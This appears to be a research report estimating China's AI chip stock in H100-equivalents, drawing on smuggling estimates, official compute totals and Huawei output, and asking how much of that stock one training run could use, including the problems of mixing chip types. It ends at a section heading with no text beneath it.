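# How much of China's AI chip stock could one training run use?

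## What has to be known to get from a national chip count to one training run?

AI accelerators are chips designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese line. Researchers try to count how many of these chips each country holds, partly because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI development. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. China's in-country stock, meaning all accelerators physically in mainland China regardless of owner, is a few million chips by the usual measure.

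China's AI chips are spread across many buildings and owners and do many kinds of work, so any one AI model trains on only some of them. Working out how many requires a few terms, a common unit for different types of chip, and one formula.

### Training, inference and clusters

Chip makers rate accelerators in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform each second. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs just under a quadrillion operations per second at the precision long standard in training.

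An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its data well. A training run is one continuous job that produces one model. Its first and usually largest stage, pre-training, uses a very large amount of text and other data. Post-training then fine-tunes the model on smaller data sets and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces the successful attempts. Here, "training run" alone means the pre-training stage. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users or do other work.

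Inference is easy to divide among chips in different cities because each user's question occupies only a small group of chips for a short time. But pre-training is a single calculation in which every part depends on the others. A run that keeps 10,000 chips busy for 90 days would take one chip nearly 2,500 years, so developers have to divide it among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A cluster is a set of accelerators on one fast network that can work on one job.

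A site is one data center campus, which can hold several clusters with no fast connection between them. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 500 systems, defines a supercomputer by campus because public reports almost never describe the network in enough detail to show whether a system could train a large model. The survey also includes systems whose networks may be too weak for large-scale training, on the ground that an owner can usually replace the network for 10 to 20 percent of the system's cost. A site's chip count is therefore best read as an upper limit on the size of its largest cluster.

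### Why each step lasts as long as the slowest chip needs

Pre-training proceeds in steps, many thousands of them. In each step the system takes a batch of data, calculates how the parameters should change, and applies the change. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, described how engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, spread this work over a cluster. They combine several methods:

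- In data parallelism, many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process their own portion of the batch. At the end of the step all the groups combine their proposed changes, and no group can begin the next step until they have done so.
- In pipeline parallelism, the chips within a group each hold a few consecutive layers of the model and pass results down the line.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single layer and must merge their partial results after each one.

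In synchronous training, a delay anywhere holds up the whole cluster. One slow chip delays the others that share its layer, which delays the pipeline and then that group's proposed changes, and every other group sits idle until those changes arrive. If 9,999 chips finish their share of a step in one second and the last chip needs 1.2 seconds, the step takes 1.2 seconds and the cluster loses about a sixth of its computing time.

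The losses are large in practice. Lin and colleagues examined 3,079 pre-training jobs that ran on a ByteDance cluster between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long each would have taken if no chip had lagged. Lagging chips slowed 42.5 percent of the jobs by at least 10 percent, and in the worst cases they wasted 45 percent of a job's allotted resources. The usual causes were uneven division of the work and pauses in the software, and only rarely faulty machines. ByteDance gave each job a single type of GPU, so these figures don't include any penalty for mixing chips. Bigger jobs in the study did not tend to be slowed more, but only 3.6 percent of the jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more, so the study is weak evidence about runs several times that size.

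Developers could avoid the waiting by letting chips proceed without synchronizing or by discarding slow chips' contributions. Lin and colleagues noted that few do, because both methods change how the model learns and may make it less accurate.

### The H100-equivalent

National stocks contain dozens of chip types whose speeds differ many times over, so a plain count of chips means little. The unit in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. It compares a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's:

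H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Nvidia's newer GB200 as 2.53 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two thirds of one.

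Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, since it rests on specifications on paper. It leaves out four things that matter.

A count in H100e leaves out the size and speed of a chip's memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the H100 and the later H200 contain the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, so each counts as exactly one H100e. But the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory that delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, and the H200 has 141 gigabytes that delivers 4.8, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a reference page by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, is a more extreme case. Pilz and colleagues put its raw computing power at a seventh of the H100's, yet it performs about as well on some inference work because its memory is fast.

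An H100e count also leaves out the speed of the links between chips. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 450 gigabytes per second for the connection among the eight H100s in one server and 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second for each chip's connection to the rest of the cluster, which is one-ninth as fast. Two chips with the same H100e rating can differ greatly in both speeds, and the slower link often limits how fast a job spanning thousands of chips can run.

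Software is the fourth omission. AMD's MI300X is faster than the H100 on paper, but Pilz and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis assessment that it is less useful for large-scale training. They expect the same shortfall in practice for Chinese chips, which lack software as mature as Nvidia's CUDA.

The H100e rating omits memory and chip-to-chip communication, which can affect inference speed more than the computing power it measures. In tests by SemiAnalysis, a rack-scale GB200 system served a model up to 55 times as fast as H100s at one particular response speed, while the H100e ratio implies a factor of 2.53. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) describes a different index, developed for Epoch AI, that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication to FLOP/s. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold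 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

Training depends more on raw arithmetic, and Pilz and colleagues recommend FLOP/s as the measure of training capability and memory speed as the measure for inference. H100e is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating what one training run could use. Immature software and weak links between chips still reduce the useful compute a run gets, which the calculation counts as lower training efficiency.

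### 8-bit and 16-bit ratings

A computer can store a number with more or fewer digits, just as one can write $15,228,349 or "$15 million". Using fewer binary digits, or bits, makes arithmetic faster but less precise. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. The H100, for example, performs 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit formats in the late 2010s, and leading laboratories have since begun to use 8-bit formats.

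The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit ratings rarely affects comparisons between chips, because most chips run twice as fast at 8-bit precision. When a maker publishes no 8-bit rating, analysts assume the same doubling. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes it for Huawei's Ascend 910C, which makes the chip worth roughly 0.8 H100e. It also has to allow for conflicting published specifications. The 16-bit rating of the older Ascend 910B ranges from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant.

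The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speed matters when estimating the size of a training run. Multiplying a stock in H100e by the H100's 8-bit speed and comparing the result with runs done in 16-bit arithmetic overstates the stock's capacity by a factor of two. The safe conversion counts each H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed, 989 trillion FLOP/s (9.89e14). Chinese sources need particular care; Pilz and colleagues found that announcements of new computing centers often give a performance figure without its precision.

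### The size of a run

The size of a training run is the total number of operations it performs:

run size (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × training efficiency × time (seconds)

Training efficiency is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It falls short of 100 percent because chips spend time fetching data from memory, exchanging results over the network and waiting for slower chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how it works out the size of published models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. Fleet utilization is a separate measure, the share of all installed chips that are working at a given moment. A company whose chips are all busy has a fleet utilization of 100 percent even if each job reaches only a third of peak speed.

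Take 10,000 H100s at 35 percent efficiency for 90 days. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, so:

10,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.35 × 7.78e6 ≈ 2.7e25 FLOP

A run of 2.7e25 FLOP (27 followed by 24 zeros) would be enough to train a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, with 400 billion parameters on about 11 trillion tokens (word fragments). This estimate uses a second method from Epoch AI, which calculates the operations as about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data.

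The estimate rises from 2.3e25 at an assumed efficiency of 30 percent to 3.8e25 at 50 percent. Epoch AI considers estimates like this, where the chips and time are known but the efficiency is assumed, accurate to within a factor of three.

The formula can also give the number of chips needed for a run of a given size. On the same assumptions, one H100 contributes about 2.7e21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 1e26 FLOP would need about 37,000 H100s. Over 180 days it would need half as many, and 10,000 H100s could finish it in eleven months.

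### The usable share

The usable share is the fraction of a chip stock that one training run could use under stated conditions. If a country held one million H100e and its largest run could use 50,000 of them, the usable share would be 5 percent. The figure is meaningful only for a specified stock, date and run length.

It matters which chips the stock counts, because Chinese firms also use offshore compute, meaning accelerators outside mainland China that they own or rent. A firm can easily use chips it doesn't own. According to Epoch AI, for example, cloud companies own almost all of the computing power that OpenAI uses and rent it to OpenAI. An in-country stock excludes offshore chips, so the share taken by a run that used them would have to be calculated from a different total.

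The date matters because stocks grow quickly and chips can't be used until they are installed. Epoch AI's sales figures count delivered chips, including some not yet in operation. In its model of OpenAI's fleet, Epoch AI assumes a lag of 1.5 to 6 months between sale and operation. Its sales figures also don't subtract retired chips, and old chips tend to stop being used for the largest runs well before they wear out. For leading designs since 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

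A longer training run needs fewer chips for the same number of operations, but it ties them up for longer. A company might be able to spare chips from its chatbot for a month but not for half a year.

Five discounts lie between a national stock and the part that one run could use:

- Mixed chips: a synchronous job runs poorly on accelerators of different speeds and makes, so a run usually draws on one type.
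- Cluster size: only chips on the same fast network can easily share a job, and no cluster holds more than a fraction of a large country's chips.
- Dispersion: the remaining chips stand at other sites, and the links between distant sites are far slower than those inside a cluster.
- Service commitments: many chips are already answering users or running researchers' experiments, and their owners would have to give up that work to free them.
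- Ownership: the chips belong to many companies and public bodies, which do not ordinarily lend them to a rival's model.

These discounts overlap, so multiplying them together would remove some chips twice.

How many of the five discounts apply depends on who is running the job and what they are willing to commit to it. Three cases cover the range. The first is one existing site, where a developer trains on the largest suitable cluster already on a single campus and all the discounts apply in full. The second is one owner, where a company commits everything it controls to one run, including chips at its other sites if it can connect them and chips that now serve its users if it is willing to move them. The third is state pooling, where the government directs several owners to put their chips into a common run. A state order could override ownership and service commitments, but it could not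 change the speed of the chips or the distance between data centers.

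## How many accelerators does China have?

China's government publishes a national computing total but doesn't list the chips behind it, and much of the country's supply was smuggled in or is located abroad. Outside researchers therefore estimate the number of chips from company accounts, estimates of factory output, court cases and press reports. The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of that total is offshore.

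### Where the chips came from

Legal sales by Nvidia and its American rival AMD account for about 460,000 H100e, and the chips sold changed with US export rules. Until October 2022, Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, and ChinaTalk estimates they bought about 198,000. When the US restricted the A100, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower links between chips. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the US restricted those too, in October 2023. Nvidia then made the much slower H20 and sold China about 1.5 million before the US halted sales in April 2025. This is the most certain part of the count, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their revenue.

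Smuggling added an estimated 452,000 H100e over 2024 and 2025, with a range of 193,500 to 1.35 million. For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2025, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and records the spread of results. The median was 312,000 H100e. It had been 240,000, but ChinaTalk raised it by 30 percent because of a court case alleging that executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, schemed to send $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

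Chinese manufacturers supplied about 904,000 H100e. Huawei accounts for 701,000 of these, with 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. The next largest suppliers by number of chips are Alibaba's chip unit T-Head (470,000), Baidu's Kunlunxin (200,000), Cambricon (170,000) and Hygon (160,000). Their chips are slow, so all nine smaller makers that ChinaTalk counted supplied only about 204,000 H100e in total, though figures for several of them stop at mid-2025. The range for domestic chips is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, mostly because analysts disagree about how to convert Huawei's chips to H100e.

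The largest and least certain part is the 1,026,000 H100e that Chinese firms use offshore, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk simulated this too, starting from known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere and scaling up to allow for undiscovered ones. The biggest variable was a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, with the American cloud company Oracle. Some deals are public. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent, the Chinese internet company, access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese provider. That is about 38,000 H100e, at about 2.5 H100e per B200.

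According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese firms could use the offshore chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. That objection applies to a run split between China and another country, but not to a run entirely inside one Malaysian data center. But a foreign government could cut off access to these chips, which is another reason to count them separately.

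Without the offshore chips, ChinaTalk's count comes to about 1.8 million H100e in China around the end of 2025. The published range for the total including offshore chips, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is too wide. Its limits are almost exactly the sums of the four sources' low ends (1.75 million) and high ends (4.82 million). The true total would lie at either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. Their errors are at least partly independent, so a proper 90 percent range would be narrower.

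### The in-country stock by type of chip

The table lists the in-country chips in ChinaTalk's count. The number of smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a separate smuggling study that restated ChinaTalk's estimate in chips. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200. Blackwell, the next generation, includes the B200.

| Type | Chips | H100e | Share of in-country H100e |
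|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 27% |
| Smuggled Nvidia (mostly Hopper and Blackwell) | 378,000 | 452,000 | 25% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 12% |
| Other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | 11% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 11% |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 6% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 | 6% |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 | 1% |
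| Total | 4.8 million | 1.8 million | |

China has nearly five million AI chips, many more than its total in H100 equivalents, because the average chip has less than 0.4 times the computing power of an H100. The H20, the most common type, makes up 31 percent of the chips but 12 percent of the computing power. The Ascend 910C and smuggled Nvidia chips together provide more than half of the computing power.

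### Counting the work instead of the chips

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated how much computing China's AI services need and worked back to the number of chips. It also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. The two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished.

The calculation has four steps:

1. All of China's inference, from chatbots to video generation and surveillance, would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
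2. Chips that serve users sit idle part of the time. If they work 55 percent of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference.
3. Training needs a further 128,000, which brings the total to roughly 558,000.
4. Many more chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting between jobs. If fleet utilization is 20 percent, the stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or about 2.8 million.

The last step divides the running total by 20 percent, which multiplies it by five. ChinaTalk took the 20 percent from conversations and from the range that other analysts commonly propose, and considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. At 10 percent the stock would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. No measurement of Chinese data centers establishes which percentage is right. An assumption of 31 percent would have matched the in-country figure of 1.8 million as closely as 20 percent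 matched the figure that includes offshore chips.

The calculation also appears to count some idle time twice. The 20 percent is the share of chips working at a given moment, but the 558,000 in step 3 already includes the idle time of the inference chips. The article's inputs imply that about 271,000 H100e are working at any one time, with 237,000 on inference and an average of about 34,000 on training (128,000 chips running four months a year at 80 percent). Dividing 271,000 by 20 percent gives a stock of 1.4 million, half the published result. A stock of 2.8 million would require fleet utilization of just under 10 percent, the bottom of the plausible range.

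The workload estimates are also rough. ChinaTalk's largest inference category, business customers, could be anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e, and the author was least confident in the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses. The agreement between the two articles is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million. The demand-side article is more useful for setting a minimum. Unless its workload estimates are far too high, China's firms need at least half a million H100e for the work they visibly do.

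### How many smuggled chips?

Smuggled chips are the most uncertain part of the in-country stock. Because smugglers favor the best models, these chips make up a larger share of computing power than of chip count. Epoch AI's study estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

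Epoch AI blended two estimates of chip smuggling. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted from the legitimate supply chain. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total: Supermicro, with about 141,000, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, with about 111,000. Both remain allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Epoch discounted the total for such errors, then scaled it up by assuming that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, a rate based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was a median of 530,000 H100e.

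The other estimate is based on sales in China's gray market, where selling the chips isn't a crime. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers that reporters had found, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. They then added a margin for buyers who import directly, which gave 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range.

The agreement among the published smuggling estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on the same CNAS study. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from that study, and Epoch AI based its gray-market estimate on the study's method. ChinaTalk's total is 452,000 H100e and Epoch AI's is 660,000, and the difference comes about equally from the number of chips and from their mix. Epoch AI estimated about 466,000 smuggled chips, against ChinaTalk's 378,000. It also assumed that around half of the 280,000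 chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e, which adds up to about 350,000 H100e from Blackwells alone. Epoch AI's mix has better support, because the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of B200s from April 2025 and a *Financial Times* investigation found that the B200 was the most widely available model on the gray market.

Trade statistics give a check that doesn't depend on court cases or dealers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100e. Malaysia is only one of several routes, so a total well below Epoch AI's lower limit of 290,000 H100e is hard to believe.

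### China's share of the world's chips

Two published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power seem to contradict each other. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis of customs records found that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China.

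The two studies count different things. The ownership figure covers only Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese customers bought legally. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips from other Chinese makers and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Five percent of the world total of about 20 million H100e is a little over one million. ChinaTalk counts about 1.16 million for the same categories, but it took much of its sales data from Epoch AI, so the two figures should be close. Adding 204,000 H100e for the other Chinese makers and 660,000 for smuggled chips brings the total to about two million, or 10 percent of the world total.

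The customs method can also count some smuggled chips, because Chinese customs may record a server that the exporting country never declared. It therefore supports a total near two million at the end of 2025, but only partly, because both methods rely on estimates of domestic production for chips that never cross a border.

### What the official totals measure

Chinese ministries report "intelligent computing power" in EFLOPS, or quintillions of operations per second. The National Data Administration put the total at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million PFLOPS, which is 1,590 EFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The agency stated the figure at 16-bit precision, as Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, reported. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that converts to:

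1,590 EFLOPS ÷ 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.6 million H100e

A reader who took the total for an 8-bit figure would halve it, to 0.8 million.

China's intelligent computing capacity was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). At 16-bit precision, that is 1.9 million H100e. The precision is a safe inference, because the March total lies almost exactly halfway between the December total and the June total, which was 2,185 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, according to Xinhua (2026). The June total converts to 2.2 million H100e. The director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million PFLOPS for the end of June, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), or 2.4 million H100e. The two official figures for June differ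 by about 10 percent.

It is harder to tell which machines these totals include. The end-2025 figure is not broken down by chip or owner. It appears to cover equipment inside China, because officials divide it by region; Internet Info Agency reported that eight national computing hubs hold nearly 90 percent. ChinaTalk counts about 1.4 million H100e of legal imports and domestic chips, or 1.8 to 2 million with smuggled chips. The official total of 1.6 million lies between these counts, so it may include some smuggled chips. It may equally include no smuggled chips but some older or weaker processors that independent researchers leave out.

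Official figures from before 2025 aren't comparable with later ones. The ministry's total was 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025) and 788 EFLOPS six months later (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*). China can't have installed nearly eight times its existing stock in half a year. Ninety EFLOPS at 16-bit precision would also be only 91,000 H100e, fewer than the number of H800s China had already bought. The ministry must have changed the precision it uses to measure computing power, its coverage, or both. The later figures form one series, since the 177 percent growth that Xinhua reported for the year to June 2026 implies a June 2025 total of 788 EFLOPS.

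Mixing units has also produced some alarming headlines. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the official total of 1,882 EFLOPS with China's entries on the Top500, a ranking of scientific supercomputers. The Top500 measures 64-bit arithmetic, which is far slower, and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best machines to it. The article cautioned that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The official total is slightly below independent researchers' estimates, so it isn't evidence of a large hidden stock.

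### What 2026 has added

Most of the new chips are Chinese. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projects that domestic designs will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market this year. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

Memory limits that output more than anything else. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Chinese firms built up more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Huawei has been drawing on its share. Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out during 2026 and divided the year's production by the memory each chip uses:

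- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity. Huawei designed this chip for inference.
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs use the remaining stockpile and HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, which Huawei scheduled for the fourth quarter, need HBM from Chinese factories (240,000 chips) or new smuggling (80,000).

Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about one in six of Huawei's chips this year. If Huawei had to rely on it alone, its output would reach only about a million H100e a year by 2028, roughly what it makes now with the help of stockpiled HBM. Much of the 2026 growth is a one-time gain, and half of the units are poorly suited to training.

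Imports could have added many more. In January 2026 the US began to consider applications to sell China the H200, which counts as one H100e, and it later approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. Beijing has held most of the chips back to reduce the country's reliance on American technology. The first deliveries came in August, and each buyer must keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November pending Beijing's approval to enter, according to two Reuters sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

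On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $25,000 each, the price Epoch AI used for H100s in several smuggling cases, that is about 96,000 chips. Some may not have entered the mainland. Reuters sources said several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, so the H200 has probably added between 50,000 and 100,000 H100e so far.

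The in-country stock covers only the mainland, so it excludes the Hong Kong chips. At the same price, 600,000 chips would be worth about $15 billion, six times Nvidia's sales for the quarter, so either most of the sales fall outside that quarter or the 600,000 figure is too high. If there are that many chips and Beijing lets them in, they would increase the stock by nearly 25% within months.

### A working figure

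To estimate the stock in China in late 2026, this report starts from about two million H100e at the end of 2025: 460,000 from legal imports, 904,000 from Chinese makers and 660,000 from smuggling. The smuggling figure is Epoch AI's, which this report uses instead of ChinaTalk's because it is based on more cases and a better-supported mix of chips.

Huawei's 2026 output is about 710,000 H100e, excluding the 950DT, which arrives too late in the year to matter yet. If Huawei produces evenly through the year and customers take three months to install the chips, about two-thirds of that output, or 470,000 H100e, is in operation by late November. H200 imports add about 70,000. This brings the total to slightly under 2.6 million.

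The sum omits the 2026 output of the smaller Chinese makers and any chips smuggled in this year, both of which would raise it. It also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired, and some of the A100s are now more than five years old. As a cross-check, the official series has been growing by about 300 EFLOPS a quarter, and at that pace it would be near 2,700 EFLOPS, or 2.7 million H100e, at the end of November.

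The working figure is 2.5 million H100e in China. If the errors in the three sources are independent, the end-2025 stock is between about 1.5 and 3 million. Adding 0.3 to 0.9 million for growth since then gives roughly 1.8 to 4 million. Smuggling accounts for most of the upper half of that range.

Offshore compute is counted separately. In the spring, ChinaTalk estimated it at one million H100e, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million, and the total has probably risen since. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, made a similar estimate by another method. Known rentals add up to about 670,000 H100e, while cloud companies worldwide had about nine million for hire at the end of 2025. King thought the true figure was closer to the lower number.

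Huawei and Nvidia chips each make up a little under half of the in-country stock, at nearly 1.2 million H100e apiece. Huawei's Ascend 910C is the largest single type, at about 0.7 million H100e. Nvidia's share consists of 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips, many of them Blackwells, and about 500,000 H100e of legally imported chips, nearly half of which are H20s.

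## Which of these chips can work on the same job?

Huawei and Nvidia chips each make up nearly half of China's stock, so a developer planning a very large run would want to combine several types of chip. Researchers have done this in tests of up to about 2,400 chips, and some of the tests lost little speed. There is no public evidence of a synchronous run that combined different types across tens of thousands of chips, and Chinese developers nearly always use one type per job. The largest single type, Huawei's Ascend 910C, made up about 27 percent of in-country computing power at the end of 2025.

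### Why the faster chips wait

Suppose each step of a job takes 6,000 units of work, and the developer has 1,000 fast chips that each do three units a second and 1,000 slow chips that each do one. On paper, Nvidia's H800 is faster than Huawei's 910B by roughly the same ratio.

| How the developer divides the work | Units per fast chip | Units per slow chip | Step time | Share of combined speed used |
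|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips only | 6 | 0 | 2 seconds | 75% |
| Evenly | 3 | 3 | 3 seconds | 50% |
| Three to one | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 seconds | 100% |

With an even split, the fast chips finish after one second and wait two more for the slow ones, so the job runs slower than it would on the fast chips alone. Giving the fast chips three times as much work as the slow ones lets both types finish together and cuts the step to 1.5 seconds.

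Even with a perfect split, the slow chips here add only a third more speed, which saves half a second per step. If extra communication and imperfect balance together add more time than that, the developer does better with the fast chips alone.

### Memory gets in the way of an uneven split

A developer can split work unevenly by giving the faster chips more of the data or more of the model's layers. Most research splits the layers, and each chip needs enough memory for the layers it holds. This requirement caused little trouble with Nvidia's older generations, because memory grew in step with speed. Across different vendors' chips, memory does not consistently increase with speed.

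*MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) works through a case with chips from two unnamed vendors. Chip X was rated at about 300 trillion operations per second and had 32 gigabytes of memory, while chip Y was rated at 256 trillion and had 64 gigabytes. X was 1.17 times as fast as Y by rating but 1.9 times as fast in training, mainly because its software was more mature. When a small model's 32 layers were divided according to training speed, X got 21 layers and ran out of memory. When they were divided to fit the memory, X got only 8 layers and stood idle about 59 percent of the time.

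The paper puts the loss at 65 percent of the two chips' combined speed, which looks too high. The chips reached 70 and 86 trillion operations per second when run separately, or 156 in total, and the joint run measured 55. But if Y works constantly at 86 and X works 41 percent of the time at 70, the pair should deliver about 115. The measured 55 is about half that, so it is probably an average per chip, and the real loss would be about 30 percent. The separate speeds also fit poorly with the 1.9-to-1 ratio, so the case is better evidence of how the problem arises than of its size.

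Software can help a chip that is short of memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when they are needed, which takes extra time. Meng and colleagues built a system that assigns this extra work only to the chips that are short of memory.

### Networks and software that don't connect

Vendors sell accelerators as complete servers, so chips of different makes connect only through the network between servers. That network is mostly standard, and its cards can move data directly from one chip's memory to another's, whatever the make.

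The incompatibility is in the software that chips use to exchange data. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, works only with Nvidia chips, and other vendors have their own. The usual workaround copies the data into the memory of the server's ordinary processor (the CPU), sends it across the network and copies it onto the other chip. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *HetCCL*, found that these copies took nearly four times as long as the copies needed for a direct transfer. Their library sends data directly between different makes of chip and achieved 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo, a common library that uses the CPU route. But when the chips had to add up their results, which data parallelism requires at every step, the mixed system reached at most 71 percent of the speed that the slower vendor's chips reached on their own.

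Data center layouts also slow communication in jobs that mix chip types. At Alibaba, each access switch, the switch nearest the servers, connects 256 to 512 chips of a single type, according to *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A mixed job therefore has to communicate across switches, and in the company's tests, chips under the same switch exchanged results with 27 percent more bandwidth than chips under different switches.

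Each vendor also has its own software for the arithmetic. Nvidia's is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN. Ascend Community, Huawei's developer site, lists CANN beside the company's own AI framework, MindSpore, and an adapter for PyTorch, the framework most developers use. Such an adapter lets a developer move a PyTorch program from Nvidia to Huawei chips, but a single job that runs on both at once still needs software to join the two systems.

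The two systems also produce slightly different numbers. Vendors add up long sums in different orders, for example, and round differently. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling series of Chinese models, these small errors can build up into significant differences over a long run. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a project on thousands of devices in which the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, diverged between hardware platforms. The engineers started with a tiny model on one device, added devices and complexity until the discrepancy came back, and fixed the problem before the main run began.

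Developers can therefore overcome the differences in precision, though this takes engineering time. A later Ling report, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), found that the average difference in loss between Nvidia's Hopper chips and another make of chip stayed within 0.1%. In these cases, developers moved a job from one type of chip to another, which is easier than running it on both together.

### How well mixed training has worked

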